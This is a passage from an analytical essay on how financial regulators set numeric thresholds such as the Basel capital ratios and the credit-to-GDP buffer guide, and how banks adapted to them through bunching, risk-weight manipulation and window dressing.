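Suppose a bank has $100 of risk-weighted assets, $4 of equity, $2 of long-term subordinated debt, $0.20 in general loan-loss reserves, and shares worth $4 more than it paid for them. The German definition counts only the equity, so the bank's ratio is 4 percent. The Basel Accord also lets it count the debt, the reserves and $1.80 of the gain on the shares, which brings its capital to $8 and its ratio to exactly the required 8 percent. The choice of 8 percent therefore depended on the definition of capital, and a committee that had insisted on equity alone would probably have had to accept a much lower number.

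### Where the number came from

Amrein calls 8 percent a compromise. Most of the banks the committee studied already had ratios between 7 and 10 percent, which is why Goodhart concluded that the figure "emerged naturally". Swiss banks exceeded the levels under discussion, British and American banks needed subordinated debt to reach them, and French and Japanese banks fell short.

After years of argument over definitions, the 8 percent minimum was surprisingly uncontroversial. Herring suggests this was because it would not inconvenience any major international bank. He also finds it odd that the Basel Committee never gave a rationale for the level. In *Banking on Basel*, Tarullo (2008), a law professor who later became a Federal Reserve governor, also found no economic derivation of the number. The committee wrote that it based the standard on "consultations and preliminary testing", and that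 the standard should be consistent with securing sound capital ratios over time.

The Basel negotiators started from how much capital banks already held and what governments would sign. To derive the minimum economically, they would have had to start from the losses banks suffer in bad years, or from the cost of bank failures, and work out how much capital was worth holding. This does not show that 8 percent was a bad choice, but the 1988 accord included no estimate of how often a bank with exactly 8 percent would fail.

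### "A minimum, or target or standard"

During the negotiations, Cooke asked whether the number was to be "a minimum, or target or standard". He reasoned that a minimum would have to be very low, because every bank would have to stay above it at all times. A target or standard could be higher, but some countries and banks would need time to reach it.

Cooke's number had to change depending on what regulators meant to do with it, which is a strong sign that he was asking his colleagues to make a decision, not to find the point where danger begins. A threshold that only marked that point would stay the same whatever regulators planned, just as a river floods at the same height whether the town responds with a warning or an evacuation.

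The accord was unclear about whether 8 percent was a target or a minimum. The committee put the figure under the heading "A target standard ratio" and then, in the same paragraph, called it a "common minimum standard". It chose a number high enough to be a target but worded it as a minimum, and gave banks four and a half years to adjust.

*In praise of stress tests* (Goodhart, 2016) faults the committee's discussion on two grounds. The committee's papers showed little awareness that banks, markets and rating agencies would treat any target as a minimum that a bank could not miss without losing its reputation. The papers also contained nothing on what supervisors should do when banks fell below the number, as they sometimes would if it really was a target. Cooke later replied to Goodhart in private correspondence that, as he remembered it, members had understood both points. They had expected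 the target to become a reputational minimum, though not to the degree that it did, and had left the response to each country's supervisors.

Cooke's reply implies that the committee's members knew they were agreeing on a number without agreeing on what would happen to a bank that missed it. Goodhart doubts that an international committee could have agreed on sanctions in any case.

A minimum that banks dare not breach also protects them less than its size suggests. Goodhart cites the economist Dennis Robertson's example of a town that tried to prevent a cab shortage by requiring at least one cab to wait at the rank at all times, which meant the last cab could never take a passenger. Similarly, a bank with 9 percent capital under an 8 percent minimum can absorb losses of only about 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets before it is in trouble with its supervisor. The other 8 percent mainly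 reassures creditors that they will get something back if the bank closes.

### Posner's explanation: norming

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, sees the Basel number as part of a wider habit. In *How Do Bank Regulators Determine Capital-Adequacy Requirements?* (2015), he argued that American regulators had repeatedly set minimums by looking at how much capital banks held and choosing a level that most already met, a practice he called norming. The regulators' own statements support him. In 1985 the Federal Reserve said that fewer than 2 percent of the state-chartered banks in the Federal Reserve System fell short of its new minimums. In 2013, when the agencies adopted the tougher Basel III rules, they said that over 95 percent of institutions already complied.

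Regulators twice chose a number that nearly every bank met, almost three decades apart and with a financial crisis in between. Weighing the cost of bank failures against the cost of more capital might also lead to such a number, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if it did so both times.

Regulators outside banking also base standards on existing practice. Masur and Posner (2019), in *Norming in Administrative Law*, find examples in American rules on water and air pollution, workplace safety and car safety. In their account, an agency surveys an industry and picks a standard within the range of existing practice, often no higher than the median, so only the firms with the worst practices have to change. Some statutes direct agencies to use this method, and in other cases agencies have read it into vague wording. Courts do something similar when they strike down a criminal punishment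 as cruel and unusual because few states impose anything so harsh.

Masur and Posner concede that norming is defensible when a regulator knows very little, since ordinary firms' practices contain at least some information about what is workable. They think its main attraction is political, because firms that already comply have no reason to fight the rule and may support it because it burdens competitors who cut corners. They mainly object that an industry's average practice may be harmful. If every factory on a river pollutes it, a rule that brings the worst one up to the average will leave the river dirty.

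This objection is especially strong for banks. Bank failures harm people other than the banks' owners, and creditors who expect a rescue do not charge a bank much extra for holding little capital. So the ordinary bank probably holds less capital than would be best for the public, and a regulator who copies ordinary practice copies that shortfall too. The result also depends on the date. If American regulators had based their minimum on ordinary practice in 1961, before the long decline in capital, they would presumably have set it much higher than they did in 1985, even though banking had not become safer in between.

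### The rival explanation: a common floor

A defender of the Basel Accord could accept all this evidence and still reject the criticism. On this view, regulators wanted to stop a race to the bottom, in which each country lets its banks hold less capital so that they can undercut foreign ones. Agreeing on a common minimum mattered more than its exact level, so it made sense to choose a number close to existing practice, which countries were most likely to accept.

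Much of the record fits this explanation. The Basel Committee named two objectives, a sounder banking system and less competitive inequality between banks from different countries. It asked countries not to let their existing standards erode during the transition. As the explanation predicts, the negotiators also focused on common definitions, without which a common number would have been meaningless.

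The explanation also makes Posner's figures weaker evidence. A minimum that 98 percent of banks already meet can still matter if it keeps their capital ratios from falling later, as banks' ratios did in the 1960s and 1970s. A count taken on the day a rule is adopted also does not show which banks raised capital because they expected the rule. By 1985 American banks had been subject to numeric minimums for up to four years, and by 2013 the Basel III standards had been public for more than two years. Finally, both figures count banks rather than assets, so thousands of small banks can keep them high even if a few very large banks, whose failure would do far more damage, do not comply.

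Some evidence suggests that the floor affected weak banks. Tufts and Moloney find that the tier 1 capital ratio at the 1st percentile of national banks rose during the transition, reaching 7.34 percent in 1993, well above the required 4 percent. But 581 national banks failed between 1985 and 1993, and losing the weakest banks would have raised this figure even without a new rule. Congress had also introduced separate penalties for thinly capitalized banks in 1991.

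The two explanations are compatible. The common floor explains why governments wanted an international number, and norming explains how they chose it. They differ on whether the height of the floor mattered. The negotiators very likely thought it did, since they started at 10 percent and made two concessions. The race to the bottom had also been under way for some time before they acted. A floor can stop a decline, but if regulators base it on banks' current capital levels, it also makes those already reduced levels the official standard. The committee kept its minimums of 4 and 8 percent for two decades.

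## What changed when regulators derived thresholds from data?

The Basel Committee published no estimate of bank failures when it set its 8 percent capital minimum in 1988. By the time it rewrote its rules in 2010, after the financial crisis, its working groups had studied past bank losses, the economic cost of crises and the credit booms that came before them. The new rules, called Basel III, therefore rest on far more evidence than the old ones. But the evidence usually pointed to a range, and regulators still had to choose a number within it.

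### How bad a year should a bank survive?

Basel III requires a bank to hold common equity, the strongest form of capital, worth at least 4.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. It adds a buffer of 2.5 percent. A bank may draw on the buffer in bad times, but it then faces limits on its dividends.

The Basel Committee's *Calibrating regulatory minimum capital requirements and capital buffers* (2010) describes the minimum as the amount of capital at which creditors still regard a bank as viable. Nobody can observe that amount. Creditors may also expect whatever past rules required, so a measure of their expectations might partly reflect those rules. The group that worked on these numbers instead assumed that creditors want a bank to be able to survive a very bad year, and set out to find how bad such years had been.

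Supervisors in seven countries divided each bank's annual net income by its risk-weighted assets. They then found the 99th percentile, counting from best to worst, so that only one result in a hundred was worse. For large banks, this figure ranged across samples from a loss of 8.66 percent to a gain of 0.89 percent, with a median loss of about 4 percent.

The working group chose the 99th percentile largely because its samples were too small for a higher one. Much work on bank capital uses the 99.9th percentile or above, but that requires at least 1,000 observations, and most countries had between 200 and 600. The group acknowledged that no percentile was theoretically correct. A year later, IMF staff acknowledged much the same about the percentile behind their composite metric for reserves.

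The period and sample depended on the data each country could supply. One country's data ran from 1981 to 2009, another's only from 2005 to 2009, and some samples covered just four banks. The group concentrated on large banks, whose worst losses were smaller relative to their assets, perhaps partly because governments had helped them. It measured losses over one year, partly because annual data were easiest to get. In the one country with quarterly data, losses over two years were 20 to 35 percent larger than losses over one year.

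Other choices would have produced quite different numbers from the same data:

| Loss that the minimum should cover | Percent of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 99th percentile, average of the samples | 3.2 |
| 99th percentile, median of the samples | 4.0 |
| 99th percentile, median of the samples that showed a loss | 4.9 |
| Worst result, median of the samples | 5.1 |
| 99th percentile, worst sample | 8.7 |
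| Worst result, average of the samples | 10.4 |

Hirtle (2011), in *How Were the Basel 3 Minimum Capital Requirements Calibrated?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, judged the 4.5 percent minimum consistent with losses at a high percentile. Her comparison allows for the fact that Basel III generally assigns more risk-weighted assets to the same loans. If a bank that used to report $100 of risk-weighted assets now reports $109, a loss of $4.90 falls from 4.9 to 4.5 percent of them. Consistency is a fairly weak test, however, since a minimum of 4 or 5 percent would also have passed. Hirtle also saw reasons to treat the measured losses as lower bounds, because the data might omit a failing bank's last and worst quarters, as well as losses that government support had prevented.

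The size of the buffer also depended on its purpose. Of 73 large banks in 14 countries, about 20 lost money over the whole crisis, from mid-2007 to the end of 2009. Their median loss before tax was 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, the same as the buffer the committee adopted, but their average loss was 4.6 percent. The working group also estimated that banks would need 7 to 12 percent to absorb crisis losses and still keep lending at a reasonable rate.

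### The cost-benefit study

A second working group asked how much capital would be best for the economy as a whole. Its results appeared in the Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010). More capital makes crises rarer, but it also makes loans dearer, so that firms and households invest and spend less. For each level of capital, the group calculated:

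Annual net benefit = (fall in the yearly probability of a crisis × cost of a crisis) − output lost because loans are dearer

In the typical model, each extra percentage point of capital reduced output by 0.09 percent. The cost of a crisis was much harder to estimate, because economists disagree about whether output ever returns to its earlier path. The group put the cost at 19 percent of a year's output if it does, 63 percent if the economy stays moderately smaller permanently, and 158 percent if the permanent damage is large. The table gives the net benefit, as a percentage of annual output, compared with a capital ratio of 7 percent.

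| Capital ratio | Crisis costs 19% of output | Crisis costs 63% | Crisis costs 158% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.87 | 2.32 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 1.71 | 4.70 |
| 13% | 0.21 | 1.96 | 5.73 |
| 15% | 0.08 | 1.92 | 5.90 |

The best ratio is 10 percent in the first case, 13 percent in the second and at least 15 percent, the highest ratio the group calculated, in the third. Raising the ratio from 10 to 11 percent costs 0.09 percent of output, regardless of how much a crisis is assumed to cost. The added safety is worth 0.25 percent of output if a crisis costs 63 percent of a year's output, which justifies the increase, but less than 0.08 percent if a crisis costs 19 percent, which is too little to justify it.

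The Basel Committee warned readers not to take the study as a recommendation for any particular number, but *The costs and benefits of bank capital* (2019), a literature review by central bank and supervisory staff, still inferred an optimum of 10 to 15 percent from it. The review found that later estimates were similar or higher, up to 25 percent. Optimal levels also vary by country. *Optimal capital ratios for banks in the euro area*, from the Dutch research institute CPB, puts them at 8 percent for Belgium and 27 percent for Cyprus.

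Basel III's minimum and buffer add up to only 7 percent, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the study's. The study's ratio describes the capital that banks actually hold, which is usually more than the rules require. A requirement of 7 percent might lead them to hold 9 or 10. The study also used older definitions of capital and risk-weighted assets. The 2019 review cites one conversion, based on American banks, that turns 10 to 15 percent into a tier 1 capital ratio of 9.3 to 15.5 percent under Basel III. The Basel III requirement for that ratio, including the buffer, is 8.5 percent. A British conversion of the study's middle case gives 16 to 19 percent.

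So the definitions may explain the gap at the bottom of the range, but they hardly explain it at the top. The study also tended to make capital look expensive, because it assumed that banks would pass the whole cost on to borrowers and that shareholders would not accept a lower return from a safer bank. Other errors could have made a higher requirement look better than it was, since lending might move to unregulated firms and past research may have exaggerated the damage from crises. On balance, the study supported a higher requirement than the committee adopted. According to Hirtle, the committee also considered the cost of the transition and the effect on individual banks. The range was wide enough to leave it plenty of room to take those into account.

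### An alarm for credit booms

To set the countercyclical buffer, which can raise a bank's capital requirement by up to 2.5 percentage points, regulators need some sign that a credit boom has become dangerous. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) offers the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the total debt of households and non-financial firms as a percentage of GDP, minus the long-term trend of that percentage.

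In the second quarter of 2006, British households and firms owed £1,789 billion and GDP was £1,286 billion, a ratio of 139.1 percent. The ratio's trend was 129.4 percent, so the gap between the ratio and its trend was 9.7 points. The guide recommends no buffer when the gap is below 2 points and the full 2.5 percent when it is above 10. In between, the buffer is 2.5 × (gap − 2) ÷ 8, which for Britain was 2.4 percent. The British gap had passed 2 points in the third quarter of 2004, three years before the crisis began.

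The result depends on the trend, which the committee calculates with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard statistical method that draws a smooth line through a series. A parameter controls how easily the line bends. Economists who study business cycles normally set it at 1,600, but the committee chose 400,000, in effect assuming that credit cycles last four times as long as business cycles.

The committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 points by comparing the gap with past crises. Banks get up to a year to raise the extra capital, so the committee wanted the gap to cross the lower threshold at least two or three years before a crisis, but not in normal times. It wanted the upper threshold low enough for the buffer to reach its maximum before major crises such as those in Japan and the United States. The guide gave no warning of some crises. In the year before the German crisis of 2007,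 the ratio averaged 11 points below its trend, because German banks had taken their risks abroad.

Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, tested the choice of indicator more formally using a signalling method, and the results supported it. For each cut-off, they treated the alarm as on whenever the gap exceeded it, and counted an alarm as correct if a crisis followed within three years. They then recorded the share of crises the alarm missed and the share of calm periods in which it went off. The noise-to-signal ratio is the rate of false alarms divided by the share of crises caught, and it is lower for a better alarm.

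Minimising that ratio alone favours alarms that almost never go off and so miss most crises. Drehmann and colleagues therefore required the alarm to catch at least two thirds of crises, saying they could not observe how policymakers would weigh missed crises against false alarms. Under this requirement, the credit gap beat every other indicator they tried, at a cut-off of 10 points. They said that requiring half or three quarters instead would not have changed their main conclusions, but by their figures the cut-off would have been 12 points for half and 6 for three quarters.

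### Can regulators measure the gap in time?

A regulator has to estimate the trend without knowing what happens next. Rapid credit growth may be a temporary boom or the start of a lasting change, and the filter places the trend differently once later data arrive. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, compared US credit-to-GDP gaps as they would have looked at the time with the same gaps calculated from data up to 2010. The revisions were about as large as the gaps. Nearly all of the revision came from the uncertain position of the trend at the end of the series, and little came from corrections to the underlying statistics.

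Under several methods of estimating the trend, banks would have needed extra capital in late 2001 and mid-2003, although the full data later showed no excess in those periods. Edge and Meisenzahl calculated that a 2 percent buffer would have left American banks up to $58.8 billion short of capital in 2001 if they also wanted to keep a margin of one percentage point. They cite an estimate that banks cut lending by $1.86 for each missing dollar of capital. At that rate, lending would have fallen by up to about $109 billion just after a recession.

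Drehmann and colleagues called this criticism misleading. They argued that regulators can't use data from the future, so the gap should be judged by whether the version available at the time warns of crises. When they recalculated the gap with hindsight, its best noise-to-signal ratio was 17 percent, against 16 percent for the real-time version. They also pointed out that some alarms counted as false are only early. The American signal of 2003, for example, came four years before the crisis, just outside their three-year window.

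The disagreement is partly about what the gap is for. Edge and Meisenzahl treat it as a measure of excess credit, while Drehmann and colleagues treat it as an alarm. The gap measures excess credit poorly, but it can still be a useful alarm if its errors do less harm than the crises it helps banks survive. Drehmann and colleagues' results cover many countries, however, and do little to reassure a regulator whose own country has had a false alarm. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a later defence of the gap, accepts that many criticisms have merit. Giese, writing about Britain, recommends adding indicators of where credit comes from and how sound it is.

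The Basel Committee never meant the guide to work automatically. It tells national authorities to publish the gap and take it into account, but leaves the decision to their judgement and expects them to explain it. *From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund) finds that European authorities have not followed the guide when setting their buffers. According to the European Central Bank (2019), only France and Slovakia had gaps above 2 points when euro area countries announced buffer increases in 2018.

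### The 90 percent debt threshold

Another threshold from 2010 went from data to politics much more directly. In *Growth in a Time of Debt*, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff grouped years between 1946 and 2009 in 20 advanced economies into four categories by the ratio of government debt to GDP, then compared growth across them. Average growth was similar in the two middle categories but slightly negative in the category above 90 percent.

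Politicians who wanted smaller deficits soon cited 90 percent as a danger line. In the United States, Paul Ryan, the Republican chairman of the House Budget Committee, described the study as conclusive evidence in his 2013 budget plan. In Europe, Olli Rehn, the commissioner for economic affairs, appealed to such research when he warned finance ministers about debt above 90 percent.

Later in 2013 Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reworked the calculation from the original spreadsheet in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*

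| Public debt as a share of GDP | Average growth, Reinhart and Rogoff (%) | Average growth, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| 30–60% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 60–90% | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Above 90% | −0.1 | 2.2 |

A faulty spreadsheet formula that left out five countries attracted the most attention, but it explained only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference in the top group. The original calculation also lacked some early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and it gave every country equal weight however many years it had spent above 90 percent. It included only one year for New Zealand in the top group, 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6 percent. That year counted as much as 19 British years in which growth averaged 2.4 percent. With the missing years restored, New Zealand's growth in the group averaged 2.6 percent.

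Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but denied selectively omitting data. They defended weighting countries equally as a way to keep one country's long spell of high debt from dominating the result. They also pointed out that even in their critics' figures, growth was a percentage point lower when debt was above 90 percent than when it was just below, and that such a difference adds up over a decade.

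That reply defends a link between high debt and slow growth, but it doesn't establish which causes the other, since slow growth also raises the debt ratio. It gives much less support to 90 percent as a threshold. The researchers chose that boundary before they calculated the averages, and in an article later in 2010 they acknowledged that drawing such lines involved arbitrary judgement. When Herndon, Ash and Pollin divided the top group, growth averaged 2.4 percent at debt between 90 and 120 percent of GDP and 1.6 percent above that, which looks more like a gradual decline than a sudden drop. A government that accepted all these figures would still have to decide how much growth to give up for the things it borrows to fund.

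### How weights pick the threshold

The credit gap is a good place to see this kind of decision at work, because Drehmann and colleagues published the error rates for each cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more crises. To choose one, a regulator has to say how bad each error is. If w is the weight on missed crises and false alarms have a weight of 1, the best cut-off is the one with the lowest total of:

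w × percentage of crises missed + percentage of calm periods with a false alarm

If missed crises and false alarms have equal weight, missing one more crisis in a hundred is as bad as sounding a false alarm in one more calm period in a hundred. Doubling the weight on missed crises makes missing that one crisis in a hundred as bad as sounding false alarms in two more calm periods in a hundred.

| Cut-off (points) | Crises missed (%) | False alarms (%) | Total, equal weights | Total, double weight on missed crises |
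|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 38 | 49 | 60 |
| 4 | 17 | 29 | 46 | 63 |
| 6 | 25 | 21 | 46 | 71 |
| 8 | 31 | 16 | 47 | 78 |
| 10 | 33 | 11 | 44 | 77 |
| 12 | 47 | 8 | 55 | 102 |
| 14 | 58 | 5 | 63 | 121 |

A regulator who weights missed crises and false alarms equally would choose a cut-off of 10 points. One who gives missed crises double weight would choose 2, the lowest cut-off that Drehmann and colleagues reported, though an even lower one might do better. Both would be reading the same table correctly. A small difference in weights is enough to change the answer, because with equal weights the totals for all cut-offs from 2 to 10 lie between 44 and 49. Weighting missed crises 1.25 times as heavily as false alarms makes 4 the best cut-off, and any weight above 1.5 makes it 2.

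Regulators can make some choices without deciding how to weigh missed crises against false alarms. An alarm based on GDP growth that caught about as many crises as the credit gap does at 10 points would go off in 42 percent of calm periods, compared with 11 percent for the credit gap, so no regulator would prefer it. Better data can also improve the error rates at every cut-off, and research can inform the weighting by estimating how often crises happen and what they cost. But the Basel Committee's figures for the cost of a crisis, 19 and 158 percent of a year's output, differ by a factor of eight. An expected-harm model for AI would need a weighting of this kind too.

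The two errors also harm different people. A false alarm burdens banks and their borrowers immediately, while after a missed crisis, workers lose their jobs and taxpayers pay for a rescue.

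## How did banks adapt to the lines drawn for them?

A threshold makes one side of a line cheaper for banks than the other, so a bank near the line has a reason to change its behavior. Regulators who derive a threshold from past data assume that banks will behave much as they did before it existed, but a bank may hold back its growth, report lower risk for the same loans, improve its figures for the reporting date only, or move business to where the rule does not apply. Some of these responses defeat the rule, while others do little harm or are what the regulator wanted.

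### Staying small

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed new requirements on banks above certain sizes. A bank with more than $10 billion in assets had to run yearly stress tests, which estimate its losses in an imagined recession, and accept a cap on the fees it charged shops for debit card payments. At $50 billion it also faced stricter capital and liquidity rules, until a 2018 law raised that threshold. A bank that grew from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion therefore became subject to both of the first requirements at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* notes that asset thresholds are objective and leave little room for arbitrage, but can create "cliff" effects of this kind.

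Regulators average a bank's assets over four quarters, so size is hard to fake, and a bank that wants to stay below a threshold has to stay small. Hou and Warusawitharana (2018), in *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision*, counted the American banks within 20 percent of each threshold before the crisis and after the Act.

| Threshold and period | Banks just below | Banks just above | Average ratio |
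|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, 2003–06 | 10.5 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| $10 billion, 2015–17 | 22.6 | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| $50 billion, 2003–06 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| $50 billion, 2015–17 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Small banks outnumber large ones, so a ratio somewhat above 1 is normal. At $25 billion, where no new duties began, the ratio was 1.4 in both periods. The bunching at $10 billion is therefore hard to dismiss, but the evidence at $50 billion is weaker because it comes from about five banks.

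In *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021) compared the growth of banks near $10 billion with that of other banks, before and after the new rules. Banks approaching the line slowed down by taking in fewer new deposits, then crossed it quickly, mainly by buying another bank. A bank that edges over the line bears the new costs with almost no extra income to pay for them, while one that buys a $2 billion rival can spread the costs over a larger business. In an earlier brief, *Bright Lines* (2018), the same researchers reported that banks nearing $10 billion had become more likely to make an acquisition, paid more for it and chose bigger targets. The 2021 paper adds that the targets were riskier, even though the law was meant to make banks safer.

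Few banks stayed below the $10 billion line permanently. Of 93 that had reached $8 billion before 2015, only three were still under $10 billion at the end of 2016. That is hard to reconcile with the 22.6 banks that Hou and Warusawitharana counted between $8 billion and $10 billion, unless most of those had only recently reached that range or the two studies define their samples differently.

Researchers disagree about whether borrowers suffered. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds expanded their lending more slowly and charged more for commercial loans. Ballew and her colleagues found no cut in lending or change in loan rates at such banks, which instead bought fewer securities. They point out that the other study used syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly and which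 are concentrated among the largest banks. When they compared each bank only with itself over time, however, their own estimates stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant. Dhasmana (2026), in *Regulatory Thresholds and the Supply of Small Business Credit*, studied small firms whose loans the government partly guarantees, and found that after Dodd-Frank, banks that crossed $10 billion charged these firms more and lent them smaller sums for shorter periods.

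The costs that banks were avoiding seem to have been modest. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, reasoned that a bank that shrinks to avoid a rule reveals what the rule would cost it. From the amount of bunching, they estimated that the duties at $10 billion cost a bank 0.41 percent of its annual profits and those at $50 billion another 0.11 percent. A $50 billion bank that earns 1.6 percent on its assets makes $800 million a year, so it would pay about $4.2 million, well below what banks usually reported. Even a small cost can produce visible bunching, because a bank often gives up little profit by not making its last few loans.

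Hou and Warusawitharana cite a study by Benjamin Kay, Mark Manuszak and Cindy Vojtech that found no strategic avoidance of the $10 billion threshold among banks subject to the cap on debit card fees. Those banks recovered the lost income by charging depositors more.

When regulators moved the thresholds, banks began bunching below the new ones. From 2020, regulators replaced the single step at $50 billion with smaller steps at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) found less bunching below $50 billion afterwards, and banks grew past that size at roughly twice the earlier rate. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, to a lesser extent, below $250 billion, where regulators mostly tighten duties that a bank already has. Five banks still grew past $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it.

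### Reporting lower risk

A bank has more room to adapt to a capital ratio than to a size limit, because it may have some say in how its risk is measured. The 1988 Basel Accord fixed the risk weights, but its successor, the Basel Committee's 2004 Basel II, let banks use their own risk models if their supervisors approved. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year and enters it into the committee's formula, which produces a lower risk weight when the probability is lower.

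Under Basel II, the small bank that wrote off $2 million of business loans and fell below 8 percent might comply without raising capital or selling loans. Its supervisor could approve a model that gives the bank's business loans an average weight of 75 percent.

| | Fixed weights | The bank's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $4 million | $4 million |
| $20 million of government bonds | 0% = $0 | 0% = $0 |
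| $40 million of mortgages | 50% = $20 million | 50% = $20 million |
| $38 million of business loans | 100% = $38 million | 75% = $28.5 million |
| Risk-weighted assets | $58 million | $48.5 million |
| Capital ratio | 6.9% | 8.2% |
| Leverage ratio | 4.1% | 4.1% |

The bank now complies without having changed its capital or its loans. If the loans really are safer than the old weight implied, the new weight is more accurate. Otherwise, the bank is as weak as before and its supervisor no longer gets a warning.

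Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. When banks got approval to use their own models, their risk-weighted assets fell on average from 51.5 to 48.6 percent of total assets. With capital unchanged, that raises the average bank's capital ratio from 10.57 to 11.21 percent.

Such a fall could have innocent causes. Banks may have moved into safer loans, the old weights may have been too high, or the models may have contained honest mistakes. Mariathasan and Merrouche tested each explanation. When they controlled for the types of loans banks held, the overall effect was no longer statistically significant, but few banks reported these details, which left only 148 annual observations. The effect persisted among weakly capitalised banks, which had the most to gain from lower weights. It was smaller where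 supervisors were stricter.

Among banks that failed or needed a rescue in 2007–10, those that did not use their own models reported rising risk beforehand, as one would expect, but weakly capitalised banks that did use them reported falling risk. Mariathasan and Merrouche concluded that manipulation explained part of the decline.

Comparing banks' average risk estimates can mislead, because different banks have different customers. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, avoided this problem by comparing the estimates of banks in the same syndicated loan. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrower, especially on large, risky and opaque loans. Their estimates also explained loan interest rates less well, a sign that they contained less information. An earlier version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*,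 put the difference in estimated default probability at up to one percentage point. That could raise the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by as much as a third, for example from 9 to 12 percent.

German supervisors approved banks' models one portfolio at a time from 2007, which created something close to an experiment. A firm could borrow from two large banks in the same year when only one of them used its estimate to set capital. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) found in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* that the estimates used to set capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than the others. For a typical borrower, this reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

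Borrowers defaulted more often than the lower estimates implied. Had banks used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion, or 76 percent, more capital for the loans under the new approach. They charged at least as much interest on these loans as on the others, so they had apparently noticed the risk when they set their prices.

When a bank moved an existing borrower to the new approach, however, its estimate did not change significantly, so bankers don't seem to have simply typed in lower numbers. The worst underestimates were for loans made after the reform. One possible reason is that a lender's doubts about a firm often come from conversations and impressions, and staff have less incentive to put those doubts into a model once a pessimistic estimate raises the bank's capital requirement. A supervisor would find such omissions very hard to detect.

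Behn and colleagues found a larger gap where banks estimated more of the formula's inputs themselves. Mariathasan and Merrouche found no such difference, but the version of the rules that gave banks the most freedom covered only small parts of the portfolios in their sample.

### Looking better on the reporting date

Some rules measure a bank only on particular days. A bank with $5 of capital and $100 of assets has a leverage ratio of 5 percent. If it lets $10 of overnight loans run off on the last day of the quarter and makes them again the next morning, it reports 5.6 percent. This practice, called window dressing, doesn't require the bank to change how it operates on other days.

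Banks can briefly lower their leverage by cutting back on repo borrowing. In a repo, one party sells a security and agrees to buy it back soon afterwards at a slightly higher price, so the deal works as a short, secured loan. Benjamin Munyan, in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (2015), found that non-American banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from a major American repo market at each quarter-end. Many of them reported their leverage as of the last day of the quarter. American banks had to report averages, so they had much less to gain from a brief withdrawal.

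The world's most important banks have a similar incentive at the end of the year. Regulators score each one on its size, its links to other banks and other features, and a higher score can bring a higher capital requirement. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2019), by Markus Behn and three other economists, found that these banks cut back a range of activities at year-end, and that those with more to gain cut back more. The Basel Committee's method limits the benefit because it measures each bank against the total for all the large banks, so a bank lowers its score only if it reduces its figures by a larger percentage than its rivals do.

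Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, used a more aggressive technique called Repo 105. A firm that raises cash through a repo normally keeps the security on its balance sheet because it will get the security back. Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105 percent of the cash it received and treated the extra 5 percent as grounds for recording a sale. It used the cash to pay off other debts just before the quarter ended, then borrowed again a few days later to buy the securities back. Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy court's examiner, reported in 2010 that this had removed about $50 billion from Lehman's balance sheet at the end of its second quarter of 2008. Lehman therefore reported net leverage, a measure of assets divided by equity, of 12.1 when it would otherwise have been 13.9.

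Lehman wanted to satisfy investors and rating agencies rather than get under a legal limit on that figure, so an informal threshold was enough to produce the behaviour.

### Moving the business out of reach

Large banks' risk-weighted capital ratios had diverged from their simple ones before Basel II took effect. The *Epilogue* to a history of bank capital in Britain, Switzerland and the United States compares 13 of the largest banks in 2000 and 2006. Their capital rose as a share of risk-weighted assets but fell as a share of total assets. At the two Swiss banks, UBS and Credit Suisse, risk-weighted assets dropped from 25 to 16 percent of total assets. UBS described itself in 2006 as "one of the best capitalised financial institutions in the world", when both banks had more debt relative to their capital than ever before. Approved models for ordinary loans came too late to explain this divergence,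 but banks had been allowed to use their own models for trading risks since 1996.

Banks could also place assets in conduits. A conduit was a legally separate company that bought mortgages, securities and other assets and paid for them by issuing commercial paper, a form of short-term debt. The bank that set it up promised to lend the conduit money if investors stopped buying the paper. The 1988 Basel Accord required $8 of capital for a $100 business loan on the bank's balance sheet but none for a promise to lend for up to one year, so banks wrote promises that ran for slightly less than a year and renewed them. American regulators closed part of the gap in 2004, when they began to require 80 cents of capital per $100 promised.

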